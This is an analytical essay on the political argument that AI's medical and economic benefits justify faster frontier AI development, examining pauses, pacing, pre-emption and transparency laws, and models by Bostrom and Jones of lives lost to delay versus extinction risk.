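# Beneficial uses of AI as a political argument for faster frontier development

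## What the argument claims and which policies it opposes

Artificial intelligence helps doctors read scans, biologists predict what a mutation will do, and security teams find flaws in software. Politicians, executives and commentators cite these uses, and much larger ones they expect soon, as reasons to reject laws or agreements that would slow the most capable AI models. They reason that if AI is going to cure diseases, slowing it down leaves people to die who could have lived. Opponents of a six-month halt to AI training made this case in spring 2023, and opponents of an industry slowdown made it again in autumn 2026.

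### Frontier models, specialised systems and applications

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a medical paper and drafting a contract. No exact definition is generally accepted, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) presents two kinds. The relative kind covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Companies accepted this kind of definition in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The second kind also considers how dangerous a model could be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such models, limits the term to highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines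 a foundation model as one that serves as the base for other models and applications.

Frontier development is the training and release of general-purpose models more capable than any that exist. A model stops counting as frontier when newer models overtake it. GPT-4 led the field when OpenAI released it in March 2023 and is now several generations old. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that a model may also stop qualifying because society has improved its defences.

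A specialised system does one kind of task. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), an opinion piece against a slowdown, gives several examples from medicine. Queen of Hearts reads electrocardiograms for heart attacks that the conventional criteria miss. Google's AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect the regulation of genes. An application is a product that a company builds on an existing model. For example, a tool that drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation can run on a general-purpose model that another firm released a year ago.

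Public debate treats different kinds of AI as one thing. An emergency doctor quoted in Townhall complains that "AI" covers the algorithm that flags a lung nodule, the tool that drafts notes and the frontier models behind the alarms about cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. Yet the same article cites heart-attack detectors and AlphaGenome as reasons to worry about the slowdown that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His proposal concerned how fast companies improve frontier models, and hospitals could keep using all of those tools under it. A more relevant example in the article is an OpenAI case study in which researchers used a general-purpose frontier model to look for antibiotics.

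Frontier dependence is the share of a benefit that nobody could get from specialised systems or existing general-purpose models. It is zero for a system that reads electrocardiograms, but may be high for one that could plan and run a whole research programme. Advocates of faster development reasonably reply that every existing general-purpose model was once at the frontier, so a long halt in 2023 would have held back applications that doctors use in 2026.

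### The four premises

Against any given policy, the full argument runs as follows.

1. AI will bring a large benefit, such as cures for diseases that kill many people.
2. The benefit depends on faster frontier development.
3. The proposed policy would delay the benefit.
4. The loss from the delay exceeds the harm that the policy would prevent.

Therefore legislators, or the companies themselves, should reject the policy.

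The moral force comes from the cost-of-delay argument, which claims that slowing AI is wrong because people will die or suffer before its benefits arrive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has even likened preventing life-saving AI to murder. People seldom state all four premises. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Fast Company's *POV*, an opinion piece against the letter, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who pointed to new applications in education, health care and food and added, "Improving GPT-4 will help." Ng at least asserted that the benefit depends on better frontier models. Townhall skips that step and goes from tools already in use to a warning that a slowdown could harm patients.

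A person can fully accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. He still wants companies to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He denies the fourth premise when the policy is a slowdown, but seems to accept something close to it when the policy is a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

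Many people agree that AI policy must weigh benefits as well as risks, even though they disagree about the result, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats this weighing as a condition of sound analysis. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of over-regulating AI are minuscule compared with those of under-regulating it. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. This second point affects the size of the loss, since a delay would lose only some years of the benefit, while a permanent stop would lose all of it.

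Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no amendment to the policy could keep most of its protection while losing less of the benefit. An exemption for medical research, for instance, might do this.

### The policies at issue

Safety and transparency laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would add review by independent organisations. Its lightest duties would fall on companies that only use other firms' AI tools, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill's June draft placed its heaviest obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI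 Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so those obligations would not cover a hospital or a small biotechnology firm. Amodei would go beyond disclosure, with compulsory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and a government power to block a model that fails. That power could hold up a release, which a duty to publish documents need not do.

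Pre-emption is a federal rule that prevents US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The argument from benefits supports this policy instead of opposing it, because people who think state laws delay cures have a reason to want pre-emption. The June draft would have barred states for three years from legislating on how companies build AI systems, but let them keep regulating how people use them. Pre-emption need not mean fewer rules overall. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was reworking it to override only state laws less stringent than the federal one.

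A pause halts the training or release of models above some level of capability or computing power. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, and NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has since pushed for a negotiated freeze with China. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it. In Amodei's version, companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to pace development without asking anyone to slow down yet.

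A state or town can limit data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models train and run, by refusing permits for new sites or restricting their size or power use. Supporters of these limits are often worried about electricity prices. Amodei sees the hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. These concerns, which have to be weighed against a delayed cure, are quite different from the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act addresses.

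### One cancer drug under each policy

Suppose a university hospital is looking for a drug against pancreatic cancer. Its researchers use a specialised system to predict the shape of a protein in the tumour, and a general-purpose model from last year to search the literature and write code. They hope next year's frontier model will propose molecules they cannot find with either. Any promising molecule must then go through safety tests and clinical trials. Amodei says getting through the American or European regulatory system typically takes seven to eight years. Suppose also that the finished drug would save 1,000 lives a year.

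A transparency law does not change the hospital's daily work. It requires the developer of next year's model to publish more, and if it also demands an audit before release, the model may reach the researchers some weeks late. If the government can block a release, the researchers could wait until the developer has fixed whatever the testers found. Pre-emption of state laws on building AI helps the programme only if one of those laws was delaying the new model, and the hospital remains under the same state rules on using AI.

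During a six-month pause, the researchers keep the protein system and last year's model, but they start their search with the new model six months late. If every later step follows in sequence, the drug also arrives six months late, and 500 more people die. But if the hospital would have had to wait half a year for a place in a trial anyway, the pause doesn't delay the drug, and nobody dies because of it. Such a wait is a bottleneck, a step that limits how soon a benefit arrives however capable the AI is. The pause also causes no deaths if last year's model turns out to be good enough to find the molecule. Pacing could cause fewer deaths than the pause or more, since it stops nothing outright and has no fixed end.

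A limit on data centres may affect work that a pause in frontier development would not. If computing power becomes scarce, a hospital may have to pay more to run a protein system or last year's model, as well as a new one.

The longest delay in the story comes from the drug's approval. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of some slow experiments once such methods work. He worries more about excessive delays to AI's products than to AI itself. A legislator who shares this view could vote for both faster drug approval and slower frontier development.

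### Competition, growth and differing state laws

Speakers rarely make the argument from benefits on its own. They usually combine it with three other arguments, and one can tell the four apart by asking what would defeat each.

The first argument concerns China. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States leads China and should keep its lead. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes his summary, "whoever wins AI, wins", and Townhall's headline applies the slogan to health care. But a treaty that slowed both countries equally, and that each could verify, would remove the worry about China, while patients would wait just as long for medical advances as they would if the United States slowed down alone. The case for staying ahead of China would also still hold if AI had no medical use.

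Fast Company's article called the 2023 pause a "gut punch to innovation", which it described as the engine of the economy. Economic growth measures output, so a cheap drug may save many lives and add little to national income, while software that places advertisements may do the opposite. Townhall mixes economic and health benefits when it cites a National Bureau of Economic Research paper's estimate that broader use of AI could save $200–360 billion a year in health care. That estimate covers money saved through wider use, and does not show how much of the saving would need a more capable model.

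Critics of state AI laws object that the laws differ from state to state. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May 2026 of a "patchwork" that could disrupt innovation. A single strict federal statute would fully meet this objection, but it might delay new models more than a dozen mild state laws do. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act present its uniform audits and incident reports as a way to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

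The soundness of these arguments doesn't depend on why somebody uses them. A company that sells frontier models gains from having fewer limits on them, which is a good reason to check its forecasts of cures but doesn't prove them wrong. Companies that call for slower development also face suspicion about their motives. When leading laboratories called for a slowdown, the smaller AI company Perplexity told NPR that scepticism is warranted whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a theory that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of a share sale, then sets it aside and judges the proposal at face value. A lobbyist's claim that a bill would delay a cancer drug should also be judged on its merits.

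An argument's political success doesn't show whether it is correct, because legislators can accept weak arguments and reject strong ones. Senators once rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1, but that vote is not evidence about whether state laws delay cures.

### Four attitudes to AI

To judge the argument's political effect one has to know what people want, and "support for AI" can mean at least four things.

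| Attitude | A survey question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| For using AI | Should hospitals use AI to help doctors read scans? |
| For developing AI | Should companies go on building AI models more capable than today's? |
| For greater speed | Should companies build more capable AI models faster than they do now? |
| For less regulation | Should there be fewer legal requirements on AI developers than there are now? |

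A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Amodei's essays imply a yes on use and development but a no on speed and regulation. Ng opposed the pause in 2023 but called rules on transparency and auditing more practical. Someone who distrusts both AI and the government might never use a chatbot and still want fewer laws about AI.

It is easy to cite evidence of one attitude as support for another. In a case against slowing AI development, Townhall cites an American Medical Association survey in which 76 percent of physicians saw advantages for patient care in AI, up from 65 percent a few years earlier. That figure concerns the use of AI, not the pace of its development. Other poll questions measure none of the four attitudes. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Lau and colleagues cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data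 centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A voter who wants faster development and a voter who wants a ban could both have given that answer.

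## Counting the lives lost to delay

The fourth premise, that a delay does more harm than good, needs an estimate of both. Marc Andreessen gave neither in the best-known passage of his essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). TechRadar quotes him as saying that AI can fix causes of death such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He described deaths as "a form of murder" if an AI that was never built would have prevented them. He had already argued for a laissez-faire policy in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to him and that he would be a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI the following week.

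Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man. But a limit on all frontier models could delay a cancer drug even if nobody is calling for slower medical AI. Fortune's other question, about the lives that AI might end, is harder for Andreessen to answer, because a delay could lead to many deaths and still prevent more.

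### A one-year delay in numbers

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI model would prevent 10 percent of all deaths and a pause delays it by a year. About 6.2 million people would then die whom the model would have saved.

Suppose also that the pause makes a catastrophe that would kill everyone less likely. Each percentage point off its probability saves, on average, 1 percent of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million. The pause therefore saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the probability by 6.2 ÷ 82, or about 0.08 percentage points. A fall from 5 percent to 4.92 percent would be enough. This is the break-even risk reduction, and in general:

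break-even risk reduction = (deaths per year × share prevented × years of delay) ÷ people alive

A shorter delay would cause proportionately fewer deaths. If an audit law held up the model by two weeks, about 240,000 people would die, and the law would have to lower the risk by only 0.003 percentage points to offset those deaths. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, either policy would have to lower its probability ten times as much. On these figures, anyone who puts the total risk below 0.08 percent must reject the one-year pause, because even eliminating the risk would not offset the deaths from the delay.

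The example assumes that no other bottleneck would have held up treatments anyway, so patients wait the full length of the delay. If they wait only a fifth of that time, the delay causes 1.24 million deaths and the break-even figure falls to 0.015 percentage points.

The calculation also treats the benefit as delayed rather than lost, and some opponents of the argument about delay think this removes most of its force. A cure that arrives in 2031 instead of 2030 still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but it comes too late for those who die in between, and they are the 6.2 million. The toll is the same if the benefit builds up slowly. Suppose the new model prevents 1 percent of deaths in its first year, 2 percent in its second, and so on up to 10 percent. A one-year delay then leaves the world one percentage point behind for ten years. That is 620,000 more deaths each year, which again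 adds up to 6.2 million.

Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours the pause. Many of the people who die each year are old, and a treatment might give each of them, say, ten more years. Bostrom assumes the average person alive has about 40 years left. On these figures, the delay means losing 62 million years of life and the catastrophe would mean losing 328 billion, so the break-even figure is 0.019 percentage points. If the treatments mainly saved children, who have more than 40 years ahead of them, counting years would favour speed.

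The pause has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more if AI would end nearly all deaths. In that case, 62 million lives are lost in a one-year delay, and the risk has to fall by 0.76 percentage points to offset them. Counting years of life instead of lives makes little difference here, because those who die waiting and those who would die in the catastrophe miss the same very long lives.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, while nearly all of them would still have the cure after a one-year delay. If 82 billion future people count as much as those alive now, the break-even figure falls to 0.007 percentage points, and it falls much further if the future is longer.

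| What changes | Cost of a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: AI prevents 10 percent of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.08 |
| A fifth of the delay reaches patients | 1.24 million lives | 0.015 |
| Years of life count, ten for each life saved | 62 million years | 0.019 |
| AI prevents nearly all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.76 |
| 82 billion future people also count | 6.2 million lives | 0.007 |

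The answer depends most on whether future people count and how many there could be, because nothing limits their number to 82 billion. If only people alive now count, it depends most on the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

The arithmetic does not show how much a pause would lower the risk, and nobody has measured that. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, expects a fall of one percentage point, which is more than any row of the table requires. Someone who makes the same guess about safety work but puts the risk at 0.1 percent expects a fall of 0.01 points, too little to justify the delay in the basic example. The two could agree completely about what AI will do for medicine. A pause might also raise the risk, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, and then it would fail the test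 whatever the death toll from the delay.

### How much future people matter

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an extreme case for speed. Bostrom assumes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and that it contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

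Yet Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no policy is likely to delay technology by more than decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, and so does an extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore judged that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that measure, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

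This conclusion depends on a total view, on which creating a happy person is good in the same way as saving one. Many people reject that and hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters for what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody suffers a loss by never being born. Bostrom saw that the person-affecting view gives speed more weight, since people now alive may die before the technology arrives. If they had no chance of living to enjoy it, he thought, extinction would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, because it would cut about 40 years from each life. If they might live for an extremely long time, they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

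### Superintelligence now, later or never

Bostrom worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure every disease and reverse ageing. People would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries and could expect to live about 1,400 years.

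His simplest case compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Remaining life expectancy is 40 years without the launch and 1,400 years if people survive it. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If survivors could expect only 60 more years, the risk would have to be below about 33 percent.

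Neither percentage is the price of a pause, which gives up only some years of the benefit. Bostrom therefore adds a third option, which is to wait. While people wait, they die at a yearly rate m₀, and safety work lowers the risk of a disastrous launch. After a successful launch they die at the much lower rate m₁. If the risk starts at p and declines at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest after a wait of

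t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

When this is zero or less, launching immediately is best. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which gives the following waits.

| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
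| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if progress is very fast.

This result depends heavily on Bostrom's assumed death rate of 1/40 a year. That rate gives everyone alive an average of 40 more years, but it assumes that a healthy child is as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, while the actual number is 62 million, or 1 in 132 people. If the starting risk is 20 percent and safety progress is 10 percent a year, using the actual rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer would be closer to ten, since the death rate of the people now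 alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's later models start from the same rate of 1/40, so they probably also overstate the loss of life from a short delay.

In those models, people should also wait longer if they care less about years in the distant future, or if the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth, because a very long life is then worth less to them. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. If life would be much better after the launch, that is a reason to launch sooner.

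The date of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full release, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this reasoning, a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

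Medical progress from less capable AI would weaken the case for speed. If a specialised system helped produce a treatment that greatly slowed ageing, most people could wait much longer for superintelligence and still be alive when it came. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if superintelligence is decades away, because new treatments need long clinical trials before they affect death rates.

Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis leaves out future generations, and his 2003 paper shows how much that omission can matter.

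### Wealth and survival in Jones's model

Andreessen and other advocates of speed promise wealth as well as health. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction each would justify. He supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, from about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years.

In Jones's first model, each year of using the AI carries a 1 percent chance of ending the world. Economists infer from the risks people accept for money that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, while growth adds 10 percent, so society should use the AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and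 they should stop using the AI once it is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the annual chance of disaster is 2 percent, the risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption from the start, so they should never begin. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Under a standard, more cautious assumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption would be up by 57 percent, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

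Jones's second model also accounts for medicine. Society now chooses once whether to adopt the AI, and any extinction happens immediately. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under the more cautious assumption.

| What the AI delivers | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 30.4% |

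Unlimited wealth adds about two percentage points to the acceptable risk, and halving the death rate adds about 24. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both are measured in years of life, while extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich. So if medical benefits turn out to be small or slow, economic growth cannot replace them in the argument, at least for people this cautious.

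In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future strengthens the case for AI. With very little discounting and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. Jones also gives a simple case in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who adds up all those years of life without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The conclusion about delays in Bostrom's 2003 paper still stands, though these results seem to contradict it, because Jones compares AI with no AI ever. Every future generation gains from longer lives in that comparison, and future generations would still get nearly all of that gain if AI were delayed by a year.

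The 29 percent in the table is also a limit for a permanent choice. In Jones's example, AI lowers the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5 percent of the population. Counting deaths alone, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Opponents of a pause who cite the 29 percent are therefore using a threshold nearly 60 times too high.

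Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay the AI for as long as the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. A correction to his code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best under some of his assumptions. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, which he lists in the slides for Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

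### Failing to save and killing

Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is a moral claim that no death toll can establish. Most people think drowning someone is far worse than failing to throw a rope to someone who is drowning, although the victim dies either way. Delaying a medicine seems closer to failing to throw the rope. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) puts the argument more carefully than Andreessen does, saying that if superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it would be "essentially letting people die". Its guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, disputes that superintelligence could do so.

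Andreessen could reply that a government that bans an AI model is preventing a rescue, which is usually worse than not attempting one. This is a good reply when the rescue is safe for everybody else. But if a rescue boat might ram a crowded ferry, a harbour master can hold it back for a few minutes without murdering the person in the water.

The distinction also applies to deaths that AI causes. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* objects that Andreessen does not use the word "murder" for deaths due to a lack of oversight. A company whose model helps to start an epidemic has done more than fail to save the victims. So anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die should accept a pause for a fall in risk even smaller than 0.08 percentage points, though the figure stays the same for those who think the two are equally bad.

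Consent raises a similar problem for Bostrom. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. But a surgeon asks the patient first, while the launch would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. Bostrom can answer that waiting also puts people at risk without their consent. Since neither course can have everyone's consent, the objection doesn't settle the matter, but it shows why a gain in average life expectancy may not be enough to justify the launch.

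### If a temporary pause became permanent

The arithmetic so far assumes that a one-year pause lasts one year, but Bostrom describes how it might last longer. Governments might postpone the restart each time it came due, like a person who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. The people in charge would probably be neither very old nor very ill, so at any given moment it would suit them to wait a little longer.

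Even a small chance that a pause will last much longer than planned matters. Suppose a one-year pause has a 5 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Its expected length is then about three and a half years, and the expected number of lives lost in the basic example rises from 6.2 million to 21 million. The break-even figure rises from 0.08 to 0.26 percentage points. That is a large increase, but smaller than the effect of assuming that AI would end nearly all deaths.

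How likely a pause is to last depends on its form. Bostrom favours one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium could last too long, particularly if public hostility to AI brought it about. The danger is greatest with a strictly enforced worldwide ban, because no country would be left to carry on the work. In most other cases, he expects competition to prevent an endless delay.

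If under-regulating AI means extinction, the basic example supports Katja Grace's view that over-regulation is by far the smaller danger, since a year's delay would lead to less than a thousandth as many deaths. But 6.2 million deaths is still a very large loss, and nothing would offset it if the regulation didn't make extinction less likely. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. A law might add paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real dangers, or it might drive the work to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI made a dangerous jump when the pause ended. Grace's comparison is therefore a good reason to accept delay from regulation that reduces the risk of extinction, but a weaker reason to prefer more regulation regardless of what it contains.

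### People with more to gain from speed

An average over 8.2 billion people hides large differences between them. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08 percent. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, someone that age who thinks only of their own survival should accept a one-year pause in exchange for a reduction in risk of less than 0.01 percentage points. A patient with a 20 percent chance of dying this year, from a disease that AI would cure in time, would need a reduction of 20 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner. He adds that giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would usually shorten the best delay.

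People don't always want what this reasoning predicts, partly because they care about more than their own survival. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother has the same mutation and was diagnosed at 45. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, a June 2026 essay for The Atlantic, Pierson agrees that now would be a wonderful time for AI to cure cancer. But she still hopes for delays, and hopes that GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model at the time, will be a disappointment.

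She gives two reasons. First, she does not think AI is likely to cure cancer soon, because medical research depends on clinical trials and on data that are slow to collect, so she doubts how much she would lose by waiting. Second, she says she would accept a longer wait for the medical gains if it gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance and war. Those harms can all occur without killing anyone, so a calculation that counts only deaths would leave them out.

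Pierson's choice is good evidence that a person can take the medical promise seriously, stand to gain from it, and still want slower progress. But she expects a cure to come too slowly for her to bet her life on it. A patient who is already dying, or who expects a cure within two years, might reasonably choose differently.

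## Whether the benefits depend on faster frontier development

A pause in frontier development leads to deaths only if some treatments need the models it delays. Some of the medical and scientific uses that people cite in this debate run on specialised systems, some run on general-purpose models that companies have already released, and others would need a model that nobody has built. One can sort them by asking whether a benefit would arrive without the next frontier model, and what else limits how soon it arrives.

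### The benefits in Townhall's article

Townhall's September 2026 article against a slowdown is a good test because it gives specific, checkable examples. The first is the 1,614 medical devices that use AI and are authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices. That number matches the FDA's list as updated on 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that puts radiology's share at 76 percent. Singh, Bapna and colleagues sorted 1,016 authorisations by function in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) and found that image analysis was the most common.

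These are specialised systems, and some are old. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a dataset that goes back to September 1995. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September 2026, no device on the list used a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) or any other generative AI. Hospitals could keep using all of these devices, and manufacturers could keep inventing new ones, even if no company released another frontier model.

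AlphaGenome is also a specialised system. Google DeepMind first announced it in June 2025, well before the September 2026 date that Townhall gives. Townhall adds that laboratories cannot test all nine billion possible mutations in the human genome. The figure is about right for single-letter changes to DNA, since each of the genome's roughly three billion letters could change to any of three others.

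Townhall's estimate that AI could save $200–360 billion a year comes from *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, which Sahni, Stein, Zemmel and Cutler published in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. They counted only uses that relied on technology available at the time and that the health system could adopt within five years. Achieving the saving would therefore require wider adoption but no new models.

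The antibiotic case study does involve a general-purpose model. In OpenAI's *Accelerating antibiotic discovery with ChatGPT*, the biologist César de la Fuente says his laboratory can find new antibiotic molecules in a few hours instead of five or six years. His team discusses ideas with ChatGPT and writes programs with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. But the laboratory also builds specialised systems. NIH's *AI tool could speed antibiotic development* describes one, APEX, which searches biological data for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that might kill bacteria, and a newer one that designs such peptides. De la Fuente says many of the molecules do kill present-day bacteria, but OpenAI names no compound and reports no clinical trial. A candidate found in a few hours is still years away from being a medicine.

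| Townhall's example | What it needs | Would it arrive without the next model? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-authorised devices | Specialised systems | Yes | Evidence that patients do better; adoption by hospitals |
| AlphaGenome | A specialised system | Yes | Experiments to confirm its predictions |
| Savings in health care | Technology from 2023 or earlier | Yes | Changes in how hospitals and insurers work |
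| Antibiotic discovery | Specialised systems and released general models | Yes, perhaps more slowly | Laboratory tests, trials and weak sales of new antibiotics |

Townhall also finds it telling that Anthropic set up biology laboratories "just days after" calling for a slowdown. Amodei made that call in September, but the company formed its biology group in the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), and R&D World reports that it bought a drug-discovery start-up in April for about $400 million in stock.

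One of Townhall's arguments withstands these objections because it doesn't assume that the benefits depend on frontier development. Alarm about frontier models could make patients, hospitals and investors distrust all medical AI, particularly if they don't distinguish between kinds of AI. But Townhall offers no evidence that this has happened, and the survey it cites found that physicians' opinion of AI had improved.

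### One drug from molecule to approval

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the drug's developers, describes the Phase IIa trial of rentosertib as the first to test a drug for which AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised systems to choose a protein called TNIK as the target and design a molecule that blocks it. The company said this took about 18 months, and it had its candidate by early 2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

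Tests in people began around the start of 2022. In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while the placebo group lost about 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence of a lasting benefit. Phase III began in July 2026, according to *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Chung, 2026). Design took 18 months, while human testing has taken four and a half years so far, and the largest trial has only just begun.

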